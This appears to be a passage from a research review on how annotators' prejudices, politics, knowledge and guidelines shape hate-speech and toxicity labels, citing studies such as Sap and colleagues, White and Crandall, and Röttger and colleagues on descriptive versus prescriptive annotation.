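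Jigsaw also didn't document who its annotators were or what they believed. As Hartmann and colleagues note, outsiders can therefore measure the service's biases but can't trace them to the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts. This also limits the pilot, because even a firm match between Perspective's scores and the ratings of people with racist beliefs wouldn't show that such people had labelled its training data. Hartmann and colleagues have archived the scores of 5.9 million texts, which will at least let researchers study the service's past output.

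### Stereotypes about particular groups

A questionnaire about racial minorities in general doesn't measure an annotator's view of the particular group in a given post. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues asked annotators about eight groups separately: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people. Annotators rated a typical member of each group from 1 to 8 on friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. The researchers combined the first three ratings into a warmth score and used intelligence as a measure of competence.

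The 857 American adults in the analysis then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven for each group, as hate speech or not. Unlike Sap and colleagues, the researchers gave annotators a definition of hate speech, which required an intention to attack a group's dignity. Annotators had to confirm that they understood it. The researchers excluded another 371 people who failed quality checks.

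Annotators applied more hate labels to posts about groups they considered more competent, with 3% more labels for each extra point of perceived competence. Over the full scale, the increase is about 23%, so an annotator who would label three of a group's seven posts as hate at the lowest competence score would label about 3.7 at the highest. Perceived warmth made no significant difference, though one might have expected it to matter more than competence if hostility were driving the labels.

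The effect is modest, and it may be larger here than in most datasets because the researchers deliberately chose posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Two of the groups are also political, so an annotator who thinks liberals are unintelligent and overlooks attacks on them shows political rather than racial bias.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues then examined the full Gab dataset, in which 18 trained annotators had labelled 27,665 posts. They had no questionnaires from these annotators, so they estimated the stereotype of each social group from how closely its name was associated with words for warmth or competence in a statistical model of English Wikipedia. Posts mentioning groups associated with competence were less likely to have a majority label of hate, the opposite of the earlier result.

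The researchers offer two explanations. The trained annotators, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, may have been especially alert to attacks on groups that people look down on. Or the dataset may contain more hateful posts about those groups, in which case the labels could be accurate. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, training and recruitment can reverse the pattern found among ordinary annotators.

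Finally, they trained three kinds of classifier on the majority labels. All three wrongly flagged harmless posts more often when the posts mentioned groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. If annotators ignored attacks on groups they think little of, one would instead expect their labels to train classifiers to miss hate. Two classifiers did miss hate more often when the group was stereotyped as incompetent, but the third missed it less often. Two of the three had also been pretrained on large amounts of other text, so part of the problem may have come from that text and not from the annotators.

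### What larger datasets add

Much larger collections of ratings exist, though they record annotators' demographics in more detail than their beliefs. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has about 136,000 labels from more than 8,000 annotators and identifies the groups that the posts target. It compares how annotators with and without a given characteristic rated posts about a given target, across 1,950 combinations of characteristic and target.

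The labels differed significantly in 900 combinations, or 46%. Annotators judging attacks on their own group differed significantly from others in 16 of 29 cases, seeing more hate in ten and less in six. Most of these differences were mild. Giorgi and colleagues call all such differences biases, but they have no correct answer to compare the labels with. They acknowledge that some differences may reflect insight that other annotators lack.

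In one of the strongest results, transgender women's labels for posts about gay people differed from other annotators' labels in 16% of comparisons, and in about 96% of those the transgender woman had chosen the more hateful label. However, the published totals imply that the whole dataset had at most 67 transgender annotators of any gender. Small differences can also be significant in a dataset this large, so the number of significant results is little guide to their size. The statistical test also treats labels as independent, although each annotator supplied about 17 of them.

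Across the whole corpus, however, *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports almost no difference between white and non-white annotators. Their average hate-speech scores were 0.07 and 0.03, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 (d = 0.02). The two results are compatible, because a group of annotators can see more hate in posts about one target and less in posts about another, and these differences can cancel out in the average. "White annotators see less hate" would therefore be a poor summary of this dataset.

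Other recent analyses disagree about how much annotators' characteristics matter. *Who and What?* (2026) covers the same Measuring Hate Speech corpus and POPQUORN, a smaller dataset of offensiveness ratings. No annotator characteristic remained as a predictor on its own in either dataset, and 11 of the 15 effects that remained in Measuring Hate Speech were features of the text, such as ethnic slurs. Politics still mattered in combination with age. Older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals.

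By contrast, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarised toxicity labels to annotators' ethnicity in every dataset it tests except the one by Sap and colleagues. Sap and colleagues likewise found no racial difference in their second study, though six annotators per post may be too few to reveal one.

None of this replicates the link between racist beliefs and ratings. Measuring Hate Speech records annotators' race, religion, income and political ideology, but not their opinions of the groups in the posts. Its annotators were American, as were those of Sap and colleagues and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, so the results may not carry over to countries with different social divisions. Sap and colleagues give caste in India as an example.

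Simulated annotators could fill the gap cheaply, but the early results are discouraging. Giorgi and colleagues instructed a language model to label each post as if it had the characteristics of the post's original annotator. The model's labels differed significantly in only 65 of the 1,950 combinations. In the 36 combinations where both people and the model showed a difference, the strength and direction of the two differences were essentially unrelated (r = −0.11). Three other models gave similar results.

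Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested three other language models without assigning them identities. The models' probability of agreeing with an annotator varied only between 0.46 and 0.55 across groups defined by gender, race and education, and the group they agreed with most changed from one dataset to another. Disagreement among the annotators predicted the models' agreement far better than group membership did. The models in both studies are old, and newer ones may imitate people better, but a developer would still need ratings from people with known attitudes to check.

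## Do these findings show prejudice or political disagreement?

Annotators who agreed with the statements in Sap and colleagues' racism questionnaire found anti-Black posts less offensive, but the correlation doesn't show why. One of the posts read, "Where is white history month? Why can't I have white pride day?" Suppose three annotators each rate it 1 out of 5. One dislikes Black people and enjoys seeing them mocked. Another believes that a post is racist only if it calls some race inferior, which this one doesn't do. The third doesn't know why the United States has a Black History Month, or that white supremacists use "white pride" as a slogan.

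If three annotators gave the same rating, one out of hostility, one out of principle and one out of ignorance, their ratings would look identical in a dataset. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have to change the case and see whose rating changes.

| Cause of the low rating | Rating of the same insult aimed at another group | Rating after someone explains the post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostility to the group | Higher, unless the annotator dislikes that group too | Much the same |
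| A principle about speech or racism | Equally low | Much the same |
| Ignorance of the history or code | Higher if the annotator knows that group's history | Higher |

Someone who supports free speech could consistently rate this post 5 and still oppose removing it, because supporting free speech doesn't require finding the post harmless. Sap and colleagues didn't ask whether a website should remove the posts, yet supporters of free offensive speech still gave the anti-Black posts lower ratings. Either their views on removal affected how they saw the posts, or something else, such as hostility, influenced both their views and their ratings.

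A narrow definition of racism should lower an annotator's racism ratings more than their offensiveness ratings. But racist beliefs predicted both ratings almost equally well, so disagreement over what "racist" means probably explains little of the association between those beliefs and the ratings.

### What the racism questionnaire measures

Besides the denial that discrimination is still a problem, the items from the Modern Racism Scale included "Racial minorities are getting too demanding in their push for equal rights". Two others were that minorities had gained more economically than they deserved, and that the government and news media had shown them more respect than they deserved. The last was that the anger of racial minorities is easy to understand, and disagreeing with it raised the score.

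None of these statements mentions disliking anyone. Feldman and Huddy (2005) explain in *Racial Resentment and White Opposition to Race-Conscious Programs* that fewer Americans now agree with openly racist statements, so McConahay and other researchers looked for statements that would let people express prejudice in a socially acceptable way. But people can also agree with these statements for other reasons. An annotator who objects to all race-based government help might agree that minorities have gained more than they deserve. The same annotator might read "I don't get government benefits just for being white", another of Sap and colleagues' anti-Black posts, as only a complaint about policy.

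Sniderman and Tetlock made this criticism of a related questionnaire, the symbolic racism scale, in 1986. According to *Distinguishing Racism from Ideology*, they argued that a high score could indicate pure racism or pure conservatism. One item states that Black people could be as well off as whites if they tried harder. Someone who agrees might also think that poor whites could be as well off as middle-class whites if they tried harder. Opposition to racial policies is also too common to be a good sign of prejudice by itself. City Journal's *The New Politics of Race* reports that four out of five white Americans opposed affirmative action, and that prejudice was a minor factor in their opposition.

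Some critics complained that the scales' statements merely restate opposition to government programmes. In response, Kinder and Sanders dropped the two statements closest to policy from a third questionnaire, the racial resentment scale, and Henry and Sears cut phrases such as "without any special favors" from the others. Feldman and Huddy report that both versions still strongly predicted white Americans' views on racial policy. *A Puzzle of Racial Attitudes* describes a more recent challenge by Carmines, Sniderman and Easter, who argue that racial resentment and the policy views it presumably explains are the same attitude.

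It is harder to tell whether the scales measure individualism, the belief that people should get ahead by their own efforts. Kinder and Mendelberg found that racial resentment predicted opposition to programmes for Black Americans but not to general programmes for the poor, while individualism did the reverse. Feldman and Huddy doubted this result because the individualism questions were unreliable, so they ran an experiment.

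Interviewers telephoned 760 white residents of New York State in 2000 and 2001 and asked how much they favoured special college scholarships for students in the top 15% of their school class. They randomly described the students as Black, white, poor, middle-class or some combination of race and class. Among liberals, racial resentment predicted opposition when the students were Black but not when they were white, as one would expect if it measures prejudice. Among conservatives, it predicted opposition whatever the students' race and was only weakly related to openly prejudiced views.

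Carney and Enos (2017) asked the resentment questions about other groups, such as Albanians. Vanderbilt Political Review's *Can We Measure Racial Resentment* presents their findings as support for the view that Republicans would score higher regardless of prejudice.

Some defenders of the scales accept that they reflect both racial prejudice and conservatism. Sears and Henry (2003), in *The Origins of Symbolic Racism*, found that the two were separate factors and that symbolic racism was related about equally to both. They see this as support for their theory that symbolic racism comes from a blend of anti-Black feeling and conservative values. But a developer who wants to know whether an annotator is prejudiced needs to separate the two, and a single score can't do that.

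The documented validation of the Modern Racism Scale is also limited. Hester, Axt and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating validity properties of 25 race-related scales*, list an original validation sample of 81 white Duke University students and no test of whether the scale's seven questions measure a single attitude. Sap and colleagues used five questions and gave them to both Black and white annotators. When Hester and colleagues analysed answers from 910,066 people to all 25 scales, many of the scales fitted the data poorly or had scores bunched at one end. Bunching at the low end, which also occurred among Sap and colleagues' annotators, makes it hard to distinguish people with little prejudice from people with none.

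Despite this mixture, the scale may still pick up some prejudice. A blog analysis, Replication Index's *Can We Measure Racism?* (2020), concedes that attitudes to egalitarian policies influence scores on the Modern Racism Scale, but concludes that Republicans are more racist on a broad range of measures that have only racism in common.

For individual annotators, though, the critics have the better case. Racist beliefs scores correlated strongly with conservatism, so most of the high scorers among Sap and colleagues' annotators were probably conservatives. If Feldman and Huddy's result also holds for this scale, a high score is weaker evidence of prejudice in conservatives than in other annotators.

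### Who defends racist speech?

In *Freedom of Racist Speech* (2017), White and Crandall avoided part of this problem by measuring feelings as well as beliefs. Their first study took place six days after a video went viral of University of Oklahoma fraternity members singing a racist song. The university had shut down the fraternity's chapter and expelled two students. The researchers asked 176 people whether these punishments violated the students' free speech. Participants also answered the symbolic racism questions, reported their emotions around Black people, and rated their warmth towards them from 0 to 100.

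More prejudiced participants were more likely to see a violation of free speech (r = 0.47). Participants who gave lower warmth ratings were also more likely to see a violation (r = −0.37), and those ratings have nothing to do with policy. Political identification made no difference once the researchers controlled for prejudice, gender and support for social hierarchy.

White and Crandall tested whether prejudiced people simply value free speech more in general. They had 251 people read that a phone company had fired a man for abusive Facebook posts about either Black people or the police. When the posts were about Black people, participants one standard deviation higher in prejudice agreed 0.93 points more strongly that the firing violated his free speech. When the posts were about the police, prejudice made no significant difference (−0.09). The pattern was the same when the researchers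 used only the warmth rating to measure prejudice.

Coworkers are a more neutral comparison than the police, because people who resent Black protesters may sympathise with the police. In the last study, 348 people read about a man who lost his job after insulting either Black people or his bosses and coworkers, in the same words. The increase was 0.97 points when the targets were Black people and 0.31 points when they were bosses and coworkers. According to the paper's abstract, prejudice did not predict support for free speech when the targets were coworkers, but the 0.31 is statistically significant (p = 0.012). So about a third of the effect appeared without any racial content. That third could reflect a real commitment to free speech, or it could arise because the symbolic racism scale, the study's only measure of prejudice, also partly measures conservatism.

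Overall, the correlation between prejudice and the free-speech defence was 0.43 for anti-Black speech and 0.09 in the three control conditions. Prejudice therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in how strongly people defended the racist speech, and sincere principle could explain much of the rest. White told Medical Xpress (2017) that it would be irresponsible to call everyone who makes the free-speech argument prejudiced.

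These participants judged punishments rather than how racist the speech was, so the studies are only indirect evidence about toxicity labels. They suggest that some of the free-speech support among Sap and colleagues' annotators came from hostility, so it would be a mistake to treat all of that support as free of prejudice.

### How far do Republicans and Democrats agree?

Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, looked for the same kind of selectivity between political parties. In December 2023, 3,357 Americans read descriptions of objectionable social media posts and decided whether to remove the posts and whether to suspend or ban the account. The researchers randomly varied whether the posts attacked Black, Jewish, Palestinian or white people, and how severe they were, from criticism to incitement.

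Republicans and Democrats were both more willing to remove attacks on Black and Jewish people than attacks on white people. Overall, participants removed the posts in 60.4% of cases when the targets were Black, 58.6% when Jewish, 54.8% when Palestinian and 54.6% when white. The researchers had expected Republicans to give priority to removing attacks on white people and Democrats to removing attacks on minorities.

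The parties differed mainly in how much they would remove. Democrats were usually 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to act, and the gap reached about 25 points for removing dehumanising posts. Some differences depended on which group a post attacked. Only Democrats gave Palestinians more protection than white people, and an attack on Black or Jewish people increased Democrats' willingness to suspend an account slightly more than it increased Republicans'.

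Solomon and colleagues conclude that Republicans' greater tolerance is relatively principled. This is compatible with White and Crandall's results, because a party can include many people who apply the principle of free speech consistently and some who invoke it only for speech they like. In White and Crandall's first study, prejudice predicted the defence of racist speech, but party did not predict it once the model included prejudice.

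However, participants in this experiment read a description of whom the posts attacked and how severely, but annotators have to work that out from the post itself. Two people who would treat a post the same way if they both considered it an attack on Black people may still disagree about whether the question about white history month is one.

### Knowing the history

*The Marley hypothesis* (Nelson, Adams and Salter, 2013) tested whether people overlook racism because they don't know its history. It compared white students at a midwestern university with Black students at two historically Black universities. The history test mixed real events with invented ones, so students couldn't do well just by believing every story about racism.

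White students did worse on the test and perceived less racism, both in isolated incidents and in society as a whole. The difference in knowledge partly explained the difference in perception, according to a press release about the study, *Claims of 'post-racial' society and other denials of racism may reflect ignorance* (2013).

The replications conflict. In *Ignoring history, denying racism*, Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues (2018) compared Black and white students at the same racially diverse university. They report that white students again knew less history, and that this explained their greater denial of systemic racism. Salter worked on both this study and the original, though. In *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism*, Strickhouser, Zell and Harris (2018) repeated the test twice in a different region and institution. They found that the gap in historical knowledge between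 white and Black participants was far smaller than before and not statistically significant, and that knowledge no longer explained the racial difference in perceived racism.

Even if the original result is right, it explains a difference between Black and white people, and the race of Sap and colleagues' annotators had little effect on how they rated the anti-Black posts. Ignorance might matter more through its effect on people's questionnaire answers. People who have never learned about present-day discrimination may sincerely agree that it is no longer a problem, which would raise their racist-beliefs score. They might also miss what is demeaning in the white history month post.

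Other posts in the set, such as the one about not liking Black doctors, need no background to understand. If ignorance were the main cause, annotators with high racist-beliefs scores should have been lenient about the white history month post and much less so about the Black doctors post. Sap and colleagues averaged each annotator's ratings over the five posts, so their published correlations can't show whether this happened.

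Annotators who know less about prejudice aren't always more lenient. Waseem's crowd workers presumably knew less about racism and sexism than the activists did, but they were more likely to label posts as hate speech.

Ignorance may also not be entirely separate from hostility. In a release from the Association for Psychological Science, Nelson and her colleagues describe ignorance as letting people overlook what might otherwise be obvious. Someone who dislikes a group has less reason to read its history. Explaining the post would help separate the two, since an annotator who was only ignorant should then raise the rating.

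### Attacks on white people, Christians, men and conservatives

If some annotators on the right overlook attacks on Black people, annotators on the left may overlook attacks on white people, Christians, men or conservatives. The Modern Racism Scale can't detect this because none of its questions is about hostility to those groups. An annotator who despises Christians could get the lowest possible score. Other scales cover some of these groups, and one of the 25 that Hester and colleagues examined measures attitudes towards white people.

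The evidence on white people gives only limited support to the worry. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, both Democrats and Republicans removed attacks on white people less readily than attacks on Black people, but Democrats were more likely than Republicans to remove the attacks on white people. A panel of Democratic annotators might therefore protect white people less than it protects Black people, but more than a Republican panel would.

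The experiment included no attacks on Christians, men or conservatives, but Solomon and colleagues cite Pradel and colleagues (2024), who studied accounts that threatened violence. Fewer than 30% of participants supported suspending an account that threatened LGBTQ people, and support was substantially lower when the targets were Christians, billionaires or supporters of a political party. The public therefore seems less willing to protect some groups than others, even from threats of violence, but Solomon and colleagues don't report whether people on the left were responsible for the difference.

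There is better evidence that people on the left can be selective about speech in general. In White and Crandall's comparison with the police, participants of average or below-average prejudice saw the firing as less of a free-speech violation when the man had insulted Black people than when he had insulted police officers. White and Crandall hadn't predicted this, and they remark that motivated reasoning isn't limited to highly prejudiced people. They also note that the result depends on how offensive the comparison speech is, so it can't show which side departed further from principle.

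Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed people false headlines that favoured one party or the other. They found some evidence that Democrats wanted to leave up false headlines that helped their own side. But the larger difference between the parties was again in general tolerance, since even when Republicans agreed that a headline was false, they were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed. Mchangama and Geer cite a 2020 Knight Foundation poll in which members of both parties opposed speech that went against their values.

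None of this evidence comes from annotators labelling a toxicity dataset, so a developer can't use it to estimate how many attacks on Christians or conservatives such a dataset misses. A fair test would have the same annotators label posts that differ only in the group attacked, and would also measure how the annotators feel about each group.

Even then, a lower rating for the attack on white people wouldn't prove hostility. Some people think racism requires social power as well as prejudice, so they would call an insult to white people rude but not racist. That is a principle about what racism means, as is the view that only claims of inferiority count as racist. A developer who accepts one of these principles as an honest reason for a low rating needs an argument for rejecting the other.

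### How much each explanation can claim

Based on Sap and colleagues' published correlations, racist beliefs could account for 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings. By a rough calculation, conservatism and support for free offensive speech could also explain about 18 of those 26 percentage points, which leaves about 8 for racist beliefs alone.

Hostility probably accounts for more than the 8 points, because White and Crandall's experiments show that prejudice leads some people to invoke free speech. But it could account for less, because some of the posts resemble statements in the questionnaire, and ignorance of discrimination can raise a person's score without any hostility. Hostility probably causes part of the association, but the size of that part is unknown.

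A principled belief in free speech is a strong explanation for the party gap over removing posts, because Republicans were more tolerant almost regardless of whom the posts targeted. It is a weaker explanation for differences in offensiveness ratings, since believing in free speech doesn't give anyone a reason to find a demeaning post inoffensive.

Ignorance is the least supported explanation so far. It is a plausible cause of low toxicity ratings for posts that rely on history or coded language, but independent researchers failed to replicate the main evidence for it, and it can't explain lenient ratings of a post as plain as the one about Black doctors.

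## Is the hatefulness of a text a matter of opinion?

The post "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" raises three separate questions: whether it offends the reader, whether it demeans a group, and whether the website should remove it. One person can answer these differently without contradicting herself. For example, a Black surgeon might have heard the remark so often that it no longer offends her, but still think it demeans Black people. She might remove it from the comments under a hospital's announcement, but leave it up in a discussion of how patients treat Black doctors, where it is useful evidence.

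If annotators rate only offence, the surgeon gives the post 1 out of 5. So does an annotator who despises Black doctors, and nobody who sees only the ratings can tell the two apart. If they rated hate separately, the surgeon would give the post a 5 and the other annotator would probably give it another 1.

People usually rate a text's offensiveness and its hatefulness similarly. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) showed 2,622 Germans and Americans eight invented social media posts each and asked separately how offensive and how hateful each post was. The two ratings correlated at 0.79 in Germany and 0.89 in the United States, partly because the posts ranged from "Women are just different from men" to "Women should be killed", and almost any two measures of severity will rise together over such a range. Views on punishment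 followed these ratings less closely. Even for extreme hate, participants showed little support for permanent bans or job loss, and mostly wanted the site to delete the post or do nothing.

### Hate as a breach of shared norms

If all three questions are matters of opinion, a prejudiced annotator's answers are as valid as anyone else's. In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) accept this conclusion for offence but reject it for hate.

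Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that offence is a personal reaction that only the annotator can report. It depends on what the annotator cares about, so an American is more likely than a European to take offence when someone burns the US flag. Racism and sexism, which they call "isms", are different because they rely on stereotypes, which people form collectively. A researcher can list a culture's stereotypes about women without asking how anyone feels about them, and people who don't believe a stereotype usually still know it. Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that a statement is hate speech if it contains such a stereotype, whether or not a particular reader objects.

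This makes hate relative to a culture and a period, but not to an individual, so an annotator can be wrong about whether a text is hateful within their culture. Their main objection to perspectivism in hate speech research is therefore that treating every annotator's view as valid gives equal standing to all positions on racism. On their account, the three annotators on the invented panel who answered 1 either honestly reported that they weren't offended, which has no bearing on whether the post is hateful, or gave a wrong answer.

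They also give three reasons why annotators get it wrong. Some stereotypes sound like compliments, such as the idea that women need protection, and others sound like biological facts. People also avoid calling a statement racist if they agree with it, because that would make them racist too. This last explanation fits the finding that annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist.

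The presence of a stereotype can't be the whole test, though. The post about Black doctors doesn't state one, so a reader has to infer the belief that Black doctors are less capable, and someone could reply that the author gave no reason at all. Conversely, an article that quotes a stereotype to criticise it isn't hateful. Annotators have to judge how an author is using a stereotype, and people can disagree about that even when they know the same culture well.

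Cercas Curry and colleagues think some annotators are better placed to judge whether a text is hateful. They draw on standpoint theory, from feminist philosophy, to argue that people are largely competent only within their own lived experience, and that no guidelines can make up for a lack of it. They recommend recruiting people with the relevant experience and letting other annotators say when they lack it. As evidence, they cite Larimore and colleagues' finding that white and non-white annotators rated some tweets differently, and they interpret this as a difference in competence. But a difference in ratings shows that one group is less competent only if there is independent reason to think the other group was right.

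### Who speaks for a culture?

Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that the boundaries of racism and sexism are blurred and that researchers often work on borderline cases. They also concede that norms change, so a correct label may not stay correct, and that it is probably impossible to recruit annotators with the right experience for every post, or even to know what that experience would be.

Borderline cases and changing norms do not make the hatefulness of a text a matter of opinion. No exact height separates tall people from everyone else, but a man of two metres is tall whatever anyone thinks. If norms change, a dataset needs to record when it was labelled and be relabelled occasionally.

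It is harder to say who decides a culture's norms. Cercas Curry and colleagues turn to the communities that hate speech targets, and describe the border of acceptable speech as something to negotiate with them continually. The researchers can't leave the decision to the majority, because they count "women need to be protected" as sexist even though many people see nothing wrong with it. If majority opinion settled the matter, a society in which most people looked down on Black doctors would contain no racism against them.

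But members of those communities disagree with one another, and some disagree with the theory. The women on Bazaid and Zubiaga's panels agreed with the men that 23 comments giving women religious advice or rules about modesty were not sexist. Some of those labels are probably wrong if sexism means assigning women a fixed role, but the labels may well be right if local women decide what is sexist in their own culture. Cercas Curry and colleagues' argument supports both conclusions, but a dataset can contain only one as the correct answer.

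In a small test of the claim about lived experience, *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate the harmfulness of 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. Half of the participants had direct experience of the topic, such as being migrants. They found the posts more relevant to their own lives than the others did (3.38 against 2.97 out of 5), but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.61).

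Some annotators in both halves also talked briefly with a language model about their own experience before they started. They gave higher harm ratings than the others (3.12 against 2.78) but agreed with one another slightly less. Several cited their own background as a reason for a lower rating. If experience simply helped people see a fact about the post, one would expect reflecting on that experience to bring their ratings closer together.

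This is weak evidence against Cercas Curry and colleagues. With 52 people in each half, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about half a standard deviation. Munir and colleagues wrote the posts to be deniable, and used broad screening questions. They also asked about harm, which is not quite the same as hate. But the result suggests that a developer can't get correct labels just by recruiting people from the right category.

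Whether a text is hateful is less a matter of opinion than whether it is offensive. Anyone who denies that "Women should be killed" attacks women is mistaken. For borderline posts, however, people can't settle the question by appealing to shared norms until someone has decided whose norms count.

### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

A developer can make that decision openly by writing a rule. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own view, so the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey, which is what a researcher studying beliefs needs. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a fixed rule whether or not they agree with it, as a company enforcing a content policy needs them to. Röttger and colleagues consider neither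 better in general.

They tested the difference on 200 tweets that earlier annotators had disagreed about. They randomly divided 60 British annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled every tweet as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None; annotators should ignore what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
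| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines; annotators should ignore their own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Average agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave a tweet the same label. Fleiss' κ corrects this for chance, with 0 being the agreement expected from guessing and 1 being perfect agreement. If every tweet had the same number of dissenters, an average agreement of 73.9% would mean about three dissenters among the 20 annotators, and 93.7% would mean fewer than one.

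Annotators given the short definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal opinion. The detailed guidelines, rather than the more objective-sounding question, seem to have raised agreement. This matters because many datasets come with a definition of only a sentence or two.

Röttger and colleagues think there is no single objective truth about hate speech, but that a developer can still use prescriptive annotation, choosing one belief and having every annotator apply it. Cercas Curry and colleagues, who claim that there is a correct answer, object that this still treats hate as inherently subjective. If a rule for labelling sexism left out flattering stereotypes, Röttger and colleagues would regard it as encoding a different belief about sexism, but Cercas Curry and colleagues would regard it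 as mistaken.

### What a rule does to prejudiced ratings

The three annotators who rated the white history month post 1 out of 5 did so for different reasons, one from hostility, one on principle and one from ignorance. A detailed rule should help most with the last two. Someone who believes that only claims of racial inferiority are racist can still report that the post meets a broader definition. Someone who doesn't know what "white pride" means can look it up in the guidelines.

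A rule that covers the post also makes the hostile annotator's rating of 1 an error, whereas in a survey of opinion it would be a true record of what the annotator thinks. A supervisor can correct the error without having to show that the annotator is prejudiced, which is a considerable advantage for a developer who has no information about annotators' attitudes.

But annotators still have to interpret the rule, and prejudice can influence how they do so. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines always have gaps and that implicit biases may persist even where the guidance is explicit. They didn't record their annotators' attitudes, so their experiment can't show whether prejudiced annotators followed the rule as well as others did.

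For *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had 43 British crowd workers relabel 1,600 posts from two existing datasets, using the relevant parts of the original guidelines. The annotators also answered questions about neosexism, which includes opposition to women's demands for equality, and about social dominance, a preference for hierarchy between groups. Those who scored high on either scale were less likely to label posts sexist. If the published coefficients are log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no labels, and an annotator with moderate neosexism called a post sexist half the time, one with high neosexism would do so about 18% of the time.

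Attitudes didn't all correlate with labels in the same direction. Annotators who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism, which includes attachment to tradition, were more likely to label posts sexist. Those with very high scores, however, did not differ significantly from the moderate group. The neosexism questions, like the Modern Racism Scale, mix hostility with opposition to policy.

Despite the guidelines, agreement was almost exactly at chance level (α = 0.02, on a scale similar to κ). Some annotators may have ignored them. By majority label, 503 posts were now sexist or misogynistic, compared with 346 under the original labels. Because every annotator received the guidelines, the study can't show how much stronger the influence of attitudes would have been without them. It does show that giving annotators a rule doesn't guarantee that they apply it in the same way. Mostafazadeh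 Davani and colleagues also gave their annotators a definition, and stereotypes still predicted the labels.

Training probably helps annotators agree. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), trained native speakers sorted tweets into hate, offensive and neutral according to Twitter's written policy, and reached a κ of 0.50. *AHA-Memes* (2026), a dataset of Arabic memes, used several rounds of training and revised its guidelines along the way. Its annotators reached 0.91 on whether a meme was hateful and 0.75 on the type of attack. The two projects used different material and different versions of κ, so the gap between 0.50 and 0.91 doesn't measure the benefit of the extra training.

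High agreement also doesn't show that the rule is fair. The guidelines for *AHA-Memes* exclude attacks on groups that themselves promote hate, such as terrorist organisations. This exception is reasonable, but it is a moral decision, and a less reasonable one could produce equally high agreement. If a rule's definition of hate left out attacks on Black people, unprejudiced annotators who followed it would give the same labels as prejudiced ones. Outsiders can read a written rule and object to it, which Röttger and colleagues consider a benefit of prescriptive annotation. But they warn that the people who write the rule may disregard marginalised people unless they include them in the process.

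### Describing a post and judging its author

One way to apply a rule for removing posts is to ask annotators only a factual question, such as whether a comment contains dehumanising language, and have software mark every such comment as a violation. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this produces the same result as asking people directly whether a comment breaks the rule.

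One of their four experiments used 2,000 online comments. In one condition, 20 annotators per comment said whether each of three features, such as obscene language, was present. If an annotator found at least one, the researchers counted a violation for that annotator. In the other condition, another 20 annotators per comment read a rule forbidding the same features and said whether the comment broke it. Logically, the two methods should find equal numbers of violations.

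Annotators who judged violations directly were more lenient than those who looked for features, as they were about the dress code. For comments the average gap was real but modest, at less than eight percentage points, compared with 15 to 20 points for school meals and pets. Only 3.5% of individual comments showed a statistically significant difference, which is no more than chance could produce at the 5% threshold. The figure rose to about 10% when the researchers told the annotators looking for features that the purpose was to assess whether comments were respectful.

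A small language model predicted people's judgements of violations about 5.5% more accurately when it was trained on direct judgements of violations instead of inferred ones. Switching to a larger model improved accuracy by only 2.1%, although results on the comments varied a good deal between training runs.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong judgement could harm someone. Prejudice can't be the general explanation, because the gap was larger for meals and dogs. But a prejudiced annotator might give the benefit of the doubt selectively, much as White and Crandall's more prejudiced participants invoked free speech selectively. If so, asking about removal adds another way for prejudice to affect the answer. Balagopalan and colleagues didn't measure attitudes, so this is a guess.

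They classify both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches as factual, since even the annotators with guidelines were asked what the post was, not whether its author had broken a rule. The distinction is less clear than that, because someone who decides that a post "meets the criteria for hate speech" can easily guess that the website may remove it. A developer can avoid relying on such guesses by asking about hate and removal separately and not using the answers to one question as labels for the other.

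### Where acceptable disagreement ends

Many dataset creators ask annotators for their opinions but also apply an unstated rule about which opinions count. Goyal and colleagues' screening test, for instance, limited the range of opinions they could collect. That may be sensible, but Fleisig and colleagues argue that researchers should state such limits in advance and explain why they discard any data. If the limits depend only on who happened to be on the panel and how they voted, people who are treated unfairly as a result have nothing specific to challenge.

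Fleisig and colleagues also want researchers to say whose judgement a task calls for. They describe a range from "democratic" tasks, such as setting a community's norms, where every member's view matters, to "expert-driven" ones, such as reading medical records. Hate speech labelling can involve both. The whole community might decide what its site forbids, and people who know the relevant history and stereotypes might then decide which posts break those rules. Prejudiced members could still vote on the rules, but membership alone wouldn't qualify them to interpret them.

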